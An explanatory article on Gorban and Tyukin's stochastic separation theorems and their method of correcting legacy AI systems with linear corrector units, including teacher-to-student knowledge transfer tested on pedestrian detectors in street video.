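# Alexander Gorban and Ivan Tyukin on knowledge transfer between AI systems

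## Correcting an AI system without retraining it, 2016 to 2017

*Knowledge Transfer Between Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) presents a method by which one AI system, the teacher, can correct another, the student, without retraining it. The method treats the teacher's answers as right and records a mistake wherever the student's answer differs. From a batch of these mistakes it computes a few small linear rules that sit beside the student and override its answer in similar cases. Ivan Tyukin and Alexander Gorban, mathematicians at the University of Leicester, wrote the paper with Konstantin Sofeykov and Ilya Romanenko. Sofeykov had posts at Leicester and at the chip designer ARM, and Romanenko had moved from ARM to Spectral Edge, an imaging company in Cambridge, by the time the paper came out.

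Gorban and Tyukin began in 2016 with only a deployed system, a list of its known mistakes and a theorem about random points. They added the teacher system later.

### The problem of the single mistake

Suppose a pedestrian detector in a camera marks a lamp post as a person. The usual remedy is to add the lamp post to the training data and retrain the network, which takes time, computing power and access to the data. Retraining also adjusts many parameters together, so fixing this mistake may damage something the network already does well. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, described repairing a mistake without affecting existing skills as the problem of non-destructive correction.

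Gorban, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *One-trial correction of legacy AI systems and stochastic separation theorems*, a paper that had circulated since 2016, considered how to correct legacy systems, meaning AI systems already in use that their owner cannot or does not want to retrain. They proposed leaving the system as it is and adding a small module called a corrector. The corrector works from a state vector, a list of n numbers describing what the system is processing at that moment (image features, internal signals, outputs, or some mix of these). It computes a linear functional, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, and changes the system's output only if the sum is above a threshold.

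Gorban and Tyukin required a corrector to be simple and quick to build, without iterative training. It must not damage the system's existing skills. The owner must also be able to fix later mistakes by adding correctors without undoing earlier ones. Over time, the legacy system acquires a network of correctors.

A single weighted sum is one of the weakest classifiers, but in high dimensions it can usually pick out one bad case among millions of good ones. In two or three dimensions it mostly can't. If a thousand points are scattered over a disc, nearly all of them have neighbours on every side, so no straight line can separate such a point from the other 999.

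### Cutting one point off from a billion

Gorban and Tyukin began with the easiest case to work through, in which random points are spread uniformly through a solid ball of radius 1 in n dimensions.

When n is large, nearly all the volume of an n-dimensional unit ball lies close to its surface. A smaller ball of radius r around the same centre has only $r^n$ of the full volume, and that fraction shrinks rapidly as n grows. For n = 100 and r = 0.9, it is about 0.00003. A point chosen at random from the unit ball therefore almost certainly lies in the thin outer shell.

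A flat boundary (a hyperplane) can be placed at distance r from the centre, at right angles to the line from the centre to one such point, x, so that x lies just beyond it, in a cap that the boundary slices off the ball. The cap fits inside half a ball of radius $\rho = \sqrt{1-r^2}$, so its share of the volume is at most $\rho^n/2$. This is tiny when n is large, although the cap looks substantial in a two-dimensional drawing. The boundary fails to separate x from another random point only if that point also falls in the cap.

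So there are two ways to fail. The point x may lie too deep in the ball, with probability $r^n$, or one of the other points may land in the cap, with probability at most $\rho^n/2$ each. With M points in all, adding up these chances gives a lower bound on the probability that the plane separates x from the rest:

$$P \;\ge\; 1 - r^n - \tfrac{1}{2}(M-1)\rho^n$$

The value of r is free. Pushing the plane outwards shrinks the cap but makes it likelier that x falls on the wrong side.

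Take 50 dimensions, a billion points and r = 0.8, so that ρ = 0.6. Then $0.8^{50}$ is about 0.000014 and $0.6^{50}$ about $8 \times 10^{-12}$. Half a billion times the second number is 0.004, and the separation probability comes out at about 0.996. (Moving the plane out to r = 0.835 does better still, about 0.9998.)

Requiring every point to be separable from all the others is a stricter condition, because separation can fail for any pair of points. The probability that the condition holds is at least $1 - Mr^n - \tfrac{1}{2}M(M-1)\rho^n$. In 100 dimensions, with $r = 1/\sqrt{2}$, both $r^n$ and $\rho^n$ equal $2^{-50}$, so for 2.7 million points the probability of any failure is at most about 0.003. Gorban and Tyukin used a slightly cruder inequality and gave the probability of success as above 0.99.

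Part of this was already known. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, credit Bárány and Füredi in 1988 and Donoho and Tanner in 2009 with showing that random points in high dimension are typically all corners of the shape they span. A plane can always separate a corner from the other points, so separability follows. The stochastic separation theorems added a formula for the plane. For points drawn uniformly from a ball, the plane's weights are the coordinates of x, the point being separated, so no search is needed and a one-pass corrector is possible.

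The 2017 figures are also very conservative. For points drawn uniformly from the same ball, Sidorov and Zolotykh (2020), in *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer*, proved that a random point is separable from n others with probability above $1 - n/2^d$, where d is the dimension. For a billion points in 50 dimensions, this puts the chance of failure below one in a million, compared with the four in a thousand above. For every point to be separable from the rest in 100 dimensions, their condition allows about $10^{14}$ points instead of 2.7 million. They counted separation by any plane, which is easier to achieve than separation by the plane from the formula. In their simulations, the two kinds of separation had similar probabilities when only one point had to be isolated. When every point had to be separable, allowing any plane made success nearly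 certain in noticeably fewer dimensions.

A second plane helps a great deal where the first one fails. If fewer than n stray points share the cap with x, another plane at right angles to the first can remove them, because so few points in general position are always separable. In 100 dimensions, again with $r = 1/\sqrt{2}$, Gorban and Tyukin found that such a pair isolates a given point from $7 \times 10^{16}$ others with a failure probability below $5 \times 10^{-9}$. On average at most about 31 strays land in the cap, and the second plane can deal with up to 99. (Cutting off several errors together needed further theorems, which came with the 2018 method.)

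### What the theorem assumes

All of these numbers depend on the assumption that the points are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same probability distribution, in this case a uniform distribution in a ball. The state vectors of a working system may not fit this assumption at all. Successive frames of a video show the same street and people, and a system's mistakes may well resemble one another. The theorems behind the first correctors required the full assumption, and later theorems relaxed it.

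Gorban and Tyukin proved a second version for points in a cube, rather than a ball, with independent coordinates. The permissible number of points again grows exponentially with dimension, but the proven growth is slow. For uniform coordinates and a 99% guarantee of isolating one given point, their bound requires about 4,500 dimensions to cover 20,000 points.

In simulations, the simple formula worked in far fewer dimensions than the cube bound requires. Gorban and colleagues generated sets of 10,000 random points and counted how many the formula could isolate. In 30 dimensions, it isolated about 99.9% of the points in a cube and 98% of points from a normal distribution. In 10 dimensions, it isolated only 27% and 16%. For sets of this size, then, the effect appears somewhere between 10 and 30 dimensions, and a data set with too few real dimensions can't rely on it.

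### The first test: a pedestrian detector

Real feature vectors don't fill a ball. They spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others, more like a very thin ellipsoid. For this reason the practical corrector uses a Fisher discriminant, a linear functional computed directly from the averages and covariances of two groups. For one mistake y, set against good cases with mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the weights are

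$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(y - m)$$

and the threshold sits where y itself just reaches it. Multiplying by the inverse covariance has the same effect as whitening the data, that is, rescaling them so that every direction has equal spread and no two directions are correlated. An ellipsoid becomes a ball again, and the cap argument applies.

For the test, Gorban and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, to distinguish pedestrians from everything else, using 114,000 images with pedestrians and 375,000 without. The network classified every training image correctly but still made mistakes on other images. The team tried to remove the false positives, where the network reported a pedestrian who was not there. They used the 4,096 numbers in the network's second-to-last fully connected layer as the state vector. The corrector came at the end of the pipeline. When it flagged a detection,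 it made the score negative, which deleted the detection.

The figure of 4,096 overstates the data's true dimension, which is what matters in the theorems. As Grechuk and colleagues point out, data that lie along a straight line are one-dimensional however many numbers describe each point. By two standard statistical criteria, the pedestrian vectors had only 13 or 45 meaningful directions. The covariance matrix was so close to singular that the team could not invert it directly. They first had to project the data onto the leading principal components, the directions of greatest spread, and they tried keeping between 50 and 2,000 of them.

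The simplest corrector skipped the covariance matrix and took its weights directly from the error, as if the data filled a ball. It removed that error but also discarded about 2% of the correct detections, averaged over 25 trials. Fisher weights prevented this loss. With 50 components, a corrector built for one false positive discarded none of the 114,000 pedestrians in the training set.

Next the team tried to remove 25 errors at once with one unit. They did not get a clean separation with 50 components, but when they kept more than 87, a single Fisher unit removed all 25 errors with no loss on the training set. This is the best result in the paper, and it goes beyond the theorem proved at the time, which covered separating only one point from the rest. However, the result is for the same images the team had used to build the corrector.

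Performance on video was more mixed. The first clip was street footage from Nottingham, 435 frames in which the detector produced 2,896 correct detections and 189 false ones. The Fisher corrector handled single false positives well and removed considerably more of them than the team had used to build it, so the correction carried over to similar cases. As the team built the single unit to correct more errors, though, it began to delete detections of real pedestrians. A support vector machine could handle more errors before this happened and removed 13 false positives without losing any correct detections, but it finds its plane by iterative training rather than in one pass.

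The number of correct detections lost varied widely between videos. On the INRIA test footage, a support vector machine corrector removed all 31 false positives while correct detections fell only from 490 to 489, which is close to ideal. On a street video from ETH Zurich, it removed all 9 false positives, but correct detections fell by 118, from 4,288 to 4,170, a bad trade for any system that has to stop for pedestrians. The team trained a new corrector for each video on false positives from that video, so the perfect removal rates show that a single plane can separate the errors it was built to separate, but not how well the same corrector would work on other footage. The losses among correct detections are more informative because those detections were not used to build the corrector.

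### The announcement of 2017

The theorems appeared in the journal *Neural Networks* in 2017. That August, the University of Leicester publicised them in *New theorems could help robots to correct errors on-the-fly*, with claims that went well beyond an experiment on detections of pedestrians who weren't there. The announcement described AI that collects error reports, acts on them immediately and stores the corrections for future versions. The university said robots could learn from their mistakes this way and "ultimately spread new knowledge amongst themselves". Gorban said many versions of AI analytics software were already running and interacting on millions of computers and gadgets.

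No one had yet published an experiment in which a correction passed from one machine to another. The first version of the knowledge transfer paper, by Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues (2017), followed within weeks.

In the University of Leicester announcement, Tyukin said that large intelligent systems need "fast non-destructive, non-iterative, and reversible corrections", and that "No such technology existed until now." That claim is easier to accept for the combination than for the parts. Fisher had published his discriminant in 1936, and reversibility comes almost automatically with any add-on module, since removing the module restores the old system. The ETH video had already cast some doubt on "non-destructive". The new part was a mathematical reason to expect that such a simple add-on would usually work.

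## The 2018 method for passing corrections from teacher to student

Building a corrector requires first judging which of the system's answers were wrong. Work on the first correctors assumed this judgement was already available. In the 2018 paper, a second AI system makes it, so the whole process can in principle run without a person.

### Disagreements become the list of errors

The set-up needs two legacy systems, a teacher and a student, that process the same inputs. As the student works, its state vectors accumulate in a set S. Wherever the two systems' outputs differ, Tyukin and colleagues register an error and put the student's state vector into an error set, $\mathcal{Y}$. This set contains k vectors, and the remaining M vectors form the set $\mathcal{M}$. An engineer who cares about only one class of image can restrict S to that class.

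The calculation uses only the teacher's answers, not its internal workings, so the teacher and student can have quite different architectures, and a human expert can take the teacher's place.

The transfer has three goals. The student should stop making the errors in $\mathcal{Y}$ and keep its existing competence on the inputs behind $\mathcal{M}$, and its owner should be able to make it "unlearn" the new material by changing only a fraction of its parameters. Tyukin and colleagues hoped this would lead to a "Nursery of AI systems" that learn quickly from each other while keeping their old skills "largely intact". The theorems give only probabilistic guarantees, so the qualifier "largely" is justified.

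The paper defines learning as one system's ability to mimic another's responses, so the "knowledge" the student receives consists only of the teacher's responses to particular cases, not its internal representation. If the teacher is wrong and the student is right, the case goes into $\mathcal{Y}$, and the method replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. If both are wrong in the same way, the case goes into $\mathcal{M}$, and the method preserves the mistake. The paper does not cover how to choose a teacher.

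A corrector also only recognises a type of case, so somebody has to decide what the student should answer instead. This is easy for a pedestrian detector, because there are two answers and the corrector can swap them, but it takes some thought with more classes. *Fast Construction of Correcting Ensembles for Legacy Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Tyukin, Gorban and colleagues, 2018) is a follow-up with refined versions of the same algorithms. In it, the designer lists the correcting actions before starting. These could include swapping a label, raising an alarm or suppressing the output.

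### The alternatives in 2018

Engineers already had several ways to transfer knowledge from one network to another. They could reuse layers of the teacher inside the student and retrain the result. They could use distillation, which trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a large one. They could also train with privileged information, meaning extra facts about the training examples that the student will not have after deployment.

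Tyukin and colleagues accepted that these methods had done well, particularly at moving knowledge from larger systems to smaller ones. But they objected that passing on even a handful of new examples requires a large training set and the computing power to use it, or else privileged information that an end user may not have. They contrasted this with evidence that single neurons in the human brain can learn new stimuli rapidly. Retraining can also cause new errors, some of which the follow-up paper attributes to the random choice of training batches.

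The comparison is a bit uneven because distillation trains a student to imitate the teacher across a whole task, whereas a corrector changes answers only near errors that someone has already collected. That may be all the owner of a camera with a few dozen known mistakes wants. Tyukin and colleagues argued that correctors need fewer resources, but did not test them against distillation.

### Cutting off several errors with one plane

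The 2017 theorems justified one plane per mistake. A teacher may flag hundreds of mistakes, so it matters whether a single plane can cut off several at once. The 2018 paper has three theorems about this. Its first theorem differs between the 2017 preprint and the journal version, and this section describes the journal version.

Theorem 1 takes k errors and M other points, all independent and uniformly distributed in the unit ball. The separating plane stands at right angles to the average of the k errors. It works with probability at least

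$$1 - k(1-\varepsilon)^n - \tfrac{1}{2}k(k-1)(1-\delta^2)^{n/2} - \tfrac{1}{2}M\Delta^{n/2}$$

Each subtracted term is the chance of one kind of failure. An error may lie deeper than ε below the surface of the ball. Two errors may be further from perpendicular than a tolerance δ allows. Or one of the M other points may fall in the cap beyond the plane, where Δ is 1 minus the square of the plane's distance from the centre. The values of ε and δ are free, and the theorem takes whichever pair gives the best bound. (In the preprint, Tyukin and colleagues multiplied chances of success instead of adding up chances of failure, and they built the plane from an auxiliary set of exactly perpendicular vectors.)

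For 2,000 dimensions and 100,000 other points, this guarantee drops once there are more than about nine errors. Tyukin and colleagues attributed this to conservative estimates and the restriction to one kind of plane. The drop occurs partly because the proof must allow for every pair of errors leaning apart by the full tolerance at once, which hardly ever happens.

Theorem 2 replaces this worst case with a property that an engineer can measure in the errors themselves. It concerns a group of m errors out of the k. For vectors of length close to 1, the inner product (multiply matching coordinates, then add) is roughly the cosine of the angle between them, so it is near 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The paper treats this as a correlation. Suppose that for every error in the group, the average inner product with the other members lies between β₂ and β₁:

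$$\beta_2(m-1) \;\le\; \sum_{j\ne i}\langle x_i, x_j\rangle \;\le\; \beta_1(m-1) \quad \text{for every } i$$

Then a plane separates the group from all M other points with probability at least

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\;\bigl(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\bigr)^k\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}(1-h^2)^{n/2}\right)^M, \qquad h = \frac{(m-1)\beta_2+(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\sqrt{m\,\bigl((m-1)\beta_1+1\bigr)}}$$

where h is the plane's distance from the centre, provided that the numerator of h and the expression under its square root are both positive.

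The proof is the cap argument again, with the average of the group in place of the single point. The plane has to sit close enough to the centre for every member to lie beyond it. A member's reach in the direction of the average depends on its own length and on how well it lines up with the others, so β₂ limits how badly the worst-placed member can do. The length of the average depends on β₁. Together they fix h. The first factor in the bound covers the chance that all the errors lie in the outer shell, and the second the chance that no other point lands in the cap. (When Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, restated the theorem, they used the exponent m instead of k, since only the group itself has to be in the shell.)

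### Why the method sorts errors into clusters

Tyukin and colleagues plotted the bound for n = 2,000, M = 100,000 and β₁ = 0.5 but did not tabulate it. The numbers below are hand calculations from the formula for a group of 15 errors, with k = m = 15 and ε = 0.01.

| Average correlation of each error with the rest | Plane's distance from centre | Other points expected in the cap, at most | Guaranteed probability |
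|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.089 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 0.153 | 0.000002 | 0.999998 |
| 0.07 to 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.0000000004 | 0.99999997 |
| exactly 0 | 0.253 | practically none | 0.99999997 |

Raising β₂ from 0 to 0.07 increases the guaranteed probability from almost zero to nearly one. The plane moves only from 0.089 to 0.179, but in 2,000 dimensions this shrinks the cap by a factor of about forty billion. When β₂ is 0, no choice of ε raises the guaranteed probability above about three in a million.

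Correlated errors are easy to separate, but the last row shows that fifteen errors exactly at right angles to one another are easy too. The first row is difficult because the range between β₂ and β₁ is wide. With β₂ = 0 and β₁ = 0.5, the group might consist of fourteen errors that point in roughly the same direction and one that is uncorrelated with them. The average then points mostly towards the fourteen, the remaining error extends very little in that direction, and the plane has to move almost to the centre of the ball to include it. Giving that error its own plane solves the problem, which is a good reason to sort errors into clusters before computing anything.

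Clustering also matters more as the list gets longer. Gorban and Tyukin note that for m uncorrelated errors, the plane's distance from the centre falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, while for positively correlated errors the distance has a bound that does not depend on m. In the example above, 100 perpendicular errors would lower the guarantee to about 4%. If each of the 100 errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with the rest, the guarantee would return to nearly 100%.

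Chance alone would rarely produce a correlation even as small as 0.07. By a standard inequality that Gorban and Tyukin quote, two random directions in 2,000 dimensions have an inner product beyond ±0.07 less than 1.5% of the time. A whole group that averages 0.07 must have something in common, such as fifteen false alarms from the same kind of street furniture. This fits poorly with the theorem's assumption that the errors are independent draws from the ball. It is a limited problem, because the proof uses that assumption only to place the errors in the outer shell. The cap argument needs the other points to be uniform and independent of the errors.

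### Errors as a single point

Theorem 3 leaves the ball for product distributions, in which every coordinate varies independently within a fixed range. The idea is neat. Take the directions in which the k errors differ from one another and ignore them, by projecting all the data onto what remains. The k errors collapse into a single point in a space of n − k + 1 dimensions, and the single-point theorem for the cube then applies. A separating plane exists with probability above 1 − ϑ as long as

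$$3(M+1) \;\le\; \vartheta\, e^{\sigma_0^4 (n-k+1)/2}$$

where $\sigma_0^2$ is a lower limit on the variance of each remaining coordinate.

Each extra error uses up only one dimension, and the errors need not resemble one another. But the bound has the same weakness as the 2017 cube result. For coordinates uniform between 0 and 1, with 2,000 dimensions, 15 errors and a 99% guarantee, it covers just two other points. The theorem also assumes that the coordinates are independent after the projection, which independence before the projection does not generally ensure. So Theorem 3 is more useful as evidence that the effect is not limited to balls than for sizing a real system. The follow-up paper proved a more practical version for product distributions, where the plane is again perpendicular to the average of the errors and positive correlation again helps.

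### The first algorithm

The preprint's Algorithm 1 turns these results into a procedure. Its first three steps try to make real state vectors look more like the points in the theorems:

1. Subtract the average of S from every state vector, so that the data have their centre at zero.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of S. If the data have no spread in some directions, or far less than in others, keep only the leading principal components.
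3. Whiten the data that remain.
4. Choose a number of clusters p, from 1 to k, and sort the errors into p clusters whose members are positively correlated on average.
5. Compute one Fisher discriminant for each cluster, to separate it from everything else in S.
6. Set its threshold to the lowest score that any error in the cluster receives.
7. Attach the resulting units to the student. If a new state vector reaches the threshold of any unit, override the student's output.

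Each of these attachments is a knowledge transfer unit. Write $\mathcal{Y}_i$ for the whitened errors in cluster i and $\mathcal{R}_i$ for all the other whitened vectors. The weights of the unit are

$$w_i = \bigl(\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{R}_i)+\mathrm{Cov}(\mathcal{Y}_i)\bigr)^{-1}\bigl(\bar{x}(\mathcal{Y}_i)-\bar{x}(\mathcal{R}_i)\bigr)$$

where $\bar{x}$ stands for the average of a set. If the cluster is small compared with S, whitening has already made the matrix close to the identity and the average of $\mathcal{R}_i$ close to zero. The weights then point almost exactly at the centre of the cluster, which is the direction in Theorem 2.

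Step 6 guarantees the first of the three goals on the collected data, because every error in a cluster triggers its own unit by construction. Only the second goal is at risk, because a single outlying error lowers the threshold for its whole cluster, and correct cases may then score above it. In the follow-up paper, Tyukin and colleagues discard any unit whose threshold is too low, which leaves some errors uncorrected to protect good answers.

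The choice of p involves a similar trade-off. With p = k, every error has its own highly selective unit, but the student needs k units, each based on only one example. With a few large clusters, the student needs fewer units, but their thresholds are lower. The paper gives no formula for p, but recommends adding clusters if the units catch too many correct cases.

For the sorting, Tyukin and colleagues suggest k-means, a standard method that groups points by distance rather than correlation. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, two that lie close together also have a large inner product, so the groups should roughly match those based on correlation. An optional step in the follow-up paper scales every whitened vector to length 1, so that a smaller distance always means a larger inner product. This scaling can also make some groups separable by a plane when they weren't before.

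K-means is iterative, although the abstract describes the method as non-iterative. Computing the discriminants requires no iteration, and the follow-up paper more carefully calls the method one-shot "when the clustering structure is fixed". Finding the best clusters can be very slow in the worst case, but finding an approximate answer takes time proportional to the amount of data.

### A second plane to spare correct cases

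If a unit also flags cases the student got right, its owner can add clusters. Owners who don't want more units can instead use Algorithm 2, which gives the unit a second linear functional. The unit then overrides the student only if both functionals flag the case.

The algorithm first builds the units as before and runs each one over the data. For each unit, it collects the correct cases that score above the threshold. If there are none, the unit is finished. Otherwise, the algorithm projects these cases and the errors in the cluster onto the unit's plane and looks for a second plane that separates the two groups there.

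A size limit ensures that this second plane exists. Let d be the number of dimensions left after step 2. If the errors in a cluster and the correct cases it catches add up to more than d, the algorithm raises p by one and repeats the clustering. Otherwise, there are at most d points in a space of d − 1 dimensions, and a plane can split that many points in any way if they are in general position. The first plane therefore has to exclude nearly all the correct cases, reducing perhaps a hundred thousand to a few dozen.

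The second functional does not depend on the direction that the first one measures, so the two planes are perpendicular. This choice goes back to the 2016 work, in which Gorban and colleagues noted that two planes can separate any point from any finite set if they meet at a sharp enough angle. But the weights of such a pair are almost exact opposites, and a small change in either plane can lose the separation. Perpendicular planes are much less sensitive to such changes.

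Algorithm 2 leaves the correct cases in S unchanged. A later correct case can still fall on the wrong side of both planes, and the owner can judge that risk only from the probabilities in the theorems.

### The price of a unit, and how to remove it

According to the abstract, the student can learn k new examples, with k much smaller than n, using "two additional inner products". These are the two weighted sums in one unit from Algorithm 2. For a state vector of 2,000 numbers, they take about 4,000 multiplications per input, which is very little even for an edge device. This figure is for one unit, but p clusters can need up to 2p inner products.

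Centring, reducing and whitening need not add to this. They are linear operations, so an engineer can build them into the weights and threshold of each functional beforehand and apply the result directly to the raw state vector. The optional scaling to length 1 is not linear, so the device has to compute the whitened vector for each input to find its length. With 2,000 numbers and 100 retained directions, this takes about 200,000 multiplications, though all the units can share the result.

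To unlearn a correction, the owner deletes its unit. This restores the student's original answers wherever no other unit changes them. If the student had been retrained instead, the owner would need a saved copy of the old system to go back. Tyukin and colleagues also suggest that a system that changes over time could keep only its most relevant units.

The smallest thing an owner can delete is a whole unit, with every correction in its cluster. To withdraw a single example, such as one the teacher got wrong, the owner has to recompute the unit without it. Layers of correctors make removal harder. In the follow-up paper, the corrected system becomes the new core system, and the next round of units corrects that system's errors. The owner can remove the latest round without affecting earlier ones, but removing an earlier round leaves the later units correcting a system that no longer exists.

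## Teaching a small pedestrian detector: the experiments of 2017 and 2018

Tyukin and colleagues tried the method on pedestrian detection in street video, the same task as in the first corrector test. This time the student was a far simpler detector than VGG-11, and the team used a second AI system, the teacher, instead of human annotations to identify its mistakes. They ran the experiment with one teacher for the 2017 preprint and a different one for the 2018 journal paper.

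### A detector that scans and a detector that checks

The experiment imitates a camera with a small processor. Embedded boards such as the Nvidia Jetson TX2 could already run some neural networks, but Tyukin and colleagues considered them too weak to run a large network like ResNet on live video. A fast detector can scan the whole frame at every position and size, but it makes many mistakes. A more accurate detector, running on a server or a stronger board, is too slow to scan the whole frame this way but fast enough to check the few dozen patches per frame that the first detector returns.

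ARM, which employed two of the paper's authors when they did the work, was showing a product with a similar division of labour. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *ARM Demonstration of the Spirit Object Detection and Localization Accelerator* describes a demonstration from May 2017 in which chips attached to two cameras detected people and streamed the detections to the cloud, where software combined them into a 3D scene.

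In this arrangement, the student can learn from its false positives but not from the pedestrians it misses, because the teacher receives only the patches that the student reports.

### The 2017 version and the teacher's own mistakes

In the preprint, the teacher was ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 11 million parameters. Tyukin and colleagues trained it on 600,000 images of pedestrians and 5.2 million images of other things. The student was a linear classifier, which computed a weighted sum of 2,016 numbers. These numbers were histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) features, an older, hand-designed way to describe an image by the strength of the edges in each direction in each small area. The team treated both systems as black boxes. A separate program computed the HOG features of each image patch, which served as the student's state vector.

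ResNet-18 took 0.01 seconds to evaluate one patch on an Nvidia K80, a graphics card for servers. Each frame of the test video produced 400,000 patches. Checking them all would take a little over an hour per frame, and about 20 days for a clip of 435 frames.

The team lowered the student's detection threshold from 0 to −0.3 so that it would find some of the pedestrians it had missed. The student then detected more pedestrians but also produced many more false alarms. ResNet-18 labelled these image patches as pedestrians or false alarms, and the team built units to tell the two groups apart.

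They tested the method on the 435-frame Nottingham clip from the earlier work, which shows 4,039 full-figure pedestrians, and on 1,208 frames from ETH Zurich, which show 8,435. On both videos, units for false positives clearly improved the trade-off between pedestrians found and false alarms. Five clusters were enough for the Nottingham clip, and so few errors reached the second stage of Algorithm 2 that the team reduced its units to one functional. The preprint does not describe holding back any errors for testing, so the gains may come mostly from errors used to build the units.

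The units for missed pedestrians also passed on some of the teacher's mistakes. Adding them noticeably increased the number of false positives at the strict end of the curves, where the student alone raises few false alarms. The team inspected the new false positives by hand and traced all of them to ResNet-18. Some patches showed no pedestrian, some showed one at the wrong size, and others showed objects that looked like people. The student had correctly rejected these patches, but the units overrode its decisions.

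### The 2018 experiment

For the journal paper, the team replaced ResNet-18 with an adapted SqueezeNet, a compact convolutional network with about 725,000 parameters. Training it on 56,000 pedestrian images, altered copies of them, and 554,000 other images took about 16 hours on a Titan Xp graphics card. The student was again a linear HOG classifier with 2,016 weights. The team trained it on a sample of the teacher's data, with 16,000 pedestrian images (55,000 after adding altered copies) and 130,000 other images.

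Tyukin and colleagues ran the Nottingham clip through the student with the threshold as low as −0.3 to collect many borderline cases. SqueezeNet confirmed about 2,000 of the student's detections and rejected about 800. The clip shows 4,039 pedestrians, so the student did not pass roughly half or more of them to the teacher.

The team then split the detections at random into one set with about 90% of them and another with the rest, and repeated this ten times. They built the units from the false positives in the larger set and the 55,000 pedestrian images in the student's training data. They used no correct detections from the video, so every pedestrian in it was new data for the units.

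Preprocessing reduced the data from 2,016 dimensions to 164. Whitening makes the average squared length of the vectors equal to the number of dimensions, but it doesn't guarantee that individual vectors are close to that average. Here the squared lengths clustered closely around 164, as they would for points in a thin shell, so in this respect the data resembled the points in the theorems. The team then scaled every vector to length 1.

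Most of the errors were uncorrelated with one another, and the team chose 30 clusters of roughly 25 errors each. One tightly correlated cluster had a threshold of about 0.76 and a looser, riskier one about 0.43, on a scale where 1 means pointing exactly along the unit's weights.

### Errors already seen, and errors held back

The paper measures precision (the share of the student's reports that SqueezeNet confirms) and recall (the share of pedestrians confirmed by SqueezeNet that the student still reports). On the larger set, both algorithms brought precision and recall close to ideal, and Algorithm 2 did somewhat better.

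The high precision is almost automatic, since Algorithm 1 by construction catches every error used to build its units. Algorithm 2's deletion of almost none of the correct detections is better evidence, because the team had not used any of those to build it. Thirty groups of false alarms from a real street could be removed while nearly all the real pedestrians from the same street stayed, as the separation theorems had predicted for much tidier data.

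On the smaller set, both algorithms raised precision slightly. Algorithm 1 also lowered recall slightly, and Algorithm 2 restored it to the original level. Tyukin and colleagues took this to mean that the units can generalise to new errors, to a degree that depends on the data. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, attributed the generalisation to correlations between the feature vectors of the false positives. That would also explain why the units generalised so little, since most of these errors were uncorrelated.

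Even this small gain comes from a fairly easy test. The team split the data by individual detection rather than by stretch of video, so a false positive in the smaller, held-back set may well show the same object as one in the larger set, a frame or two later. At the thresholds used for the results, the larger set contained at most 400 false positives, which implies at most about 45 in the smaller one. Averaging over ten splits makes the results less noisy, but all ten splits come from the same clip.

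Some errors also go uncounted because SqueezeNet's labels, rather than human annotations, determined which detections were treated as correct. Checking by eye, the team found a few dozen false positives among the detections SqueezeNet had confirmed, perhaps one or two in a hundred, and disregarded them as negligible. That is reasonable for testing whether the student can imitate the teacher, but it means that inherited mistakes like those of 2017 count as successes in the 2018 figures. The recall figure also leaves out any pedestrians the student never reported.

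### Recovering missed pedestrians

The 2018 paper contains one smaller test on pedestrians the student had missed. The team collected 717 patches the student had only just rejected, with scores between −0.3 and 0. SqueezeNet labelled 307 of them as pedestrians and 410 as something else. The team picked one of the pedestrian patches, used its whitened feature vector as the weights of a single unit, and counted how many patches of each kind the unit accepted at each of six thresholds.

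The last column below, calculated by hand, gives the number of non-pedestrians the unit would accept if their vectors pointed in random directions in 164 dimensions.

| Threshold | Missed pedestrians recovered, of 307 | Non-pedestrians accepted, of 410 | Non-pedestrians expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 137 | 169 | 107 |
| 0.10 | 87 | 86 | 41 |
| 0.15 | 45 | 35 | 11 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 14 | 2 |
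| 0.25 | 8 | 2 | under 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0 | under 1 |

At 0.05, the unit accepted 45% of the pedestrians and 41% of the non-pedestrians, so it barely told them apart. At 0.20, the two rates were equal at about 3%. Tyukin and colleagues preferred 0.25, where the unit recovered 8 pedestrians and let through 2 non-pedestrians.

One of those 8 is presumably the patch that supplied the weights. A vector of length 1 always scores 1 against itself, so this patch passes at every threshold, and it must be the only one that passes at 0.30. At its best setting, the unit therefore recovered seven new pedestrians and made two mistakes. If it could not distinguish the groups, a split at least that favourable would still occur about 4% of the time, and the team chose the threshold after seeing all six results.

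Tyukin and colleagues took the table to show how selective a single plane becomes in high dimension. The counts do fall steeply, but more slowly than they would for random directions. At 0.15 the unit accepted about three times as many non-pedestrians as the calculation predicts, and at 0.20 about seven times as many. All 717 patches had nearly passed as pedestrians, so they probably share features, which would make the patches that most need separating the least like independent random points.

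### Running time and storage

Preprocessing took an average of 23.5 seconds on an Apple laptop. Building all the units then took 1 millisecond with Algorithm 1 and 24 milliseconds with Algorithm 2. Retraining the student took several minutes, and retraining the teacher took hours.

The millisecond figures apply when the owner has already preprocessed the data and is adding corrections, as the team did in the test on missed pedestrians. A first correction takes about 24 seconds, compared with several minutes for retraining. None of these times includes the time the teacher takes to label the detections. The paper also does not report how accurate the student would have been after several minutes of retraining with the 800 false positives added, which is the obvious alternative for such a small classifier. Tyukin and colleagues say only that retraining cannot guarantee that particular errors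 will be removed.

The comparison is less favourable for storage because the student is so small. The student is one linear functional on 2,016 features, and a unit that works directly on those features needs another of the same size. The paper gives no storage figures, so this comparison is an estimate from its dimensions, assuming four bytes per number and leaving out thresholds and averages.

| Component | Numbers to store | Approximate size |
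|---|---|---|
| Student | 2,016 | 8 KB |
| 30 functionals on raw features (Algorithm 1) | 60,480 | 240 KB |
| 60 functionals on raw features (Algorithm 2) | 120,960 | 480 KB |
| Projection to 164 dimensions, plus 30 functionals | 335,544 | 1.3 MB |
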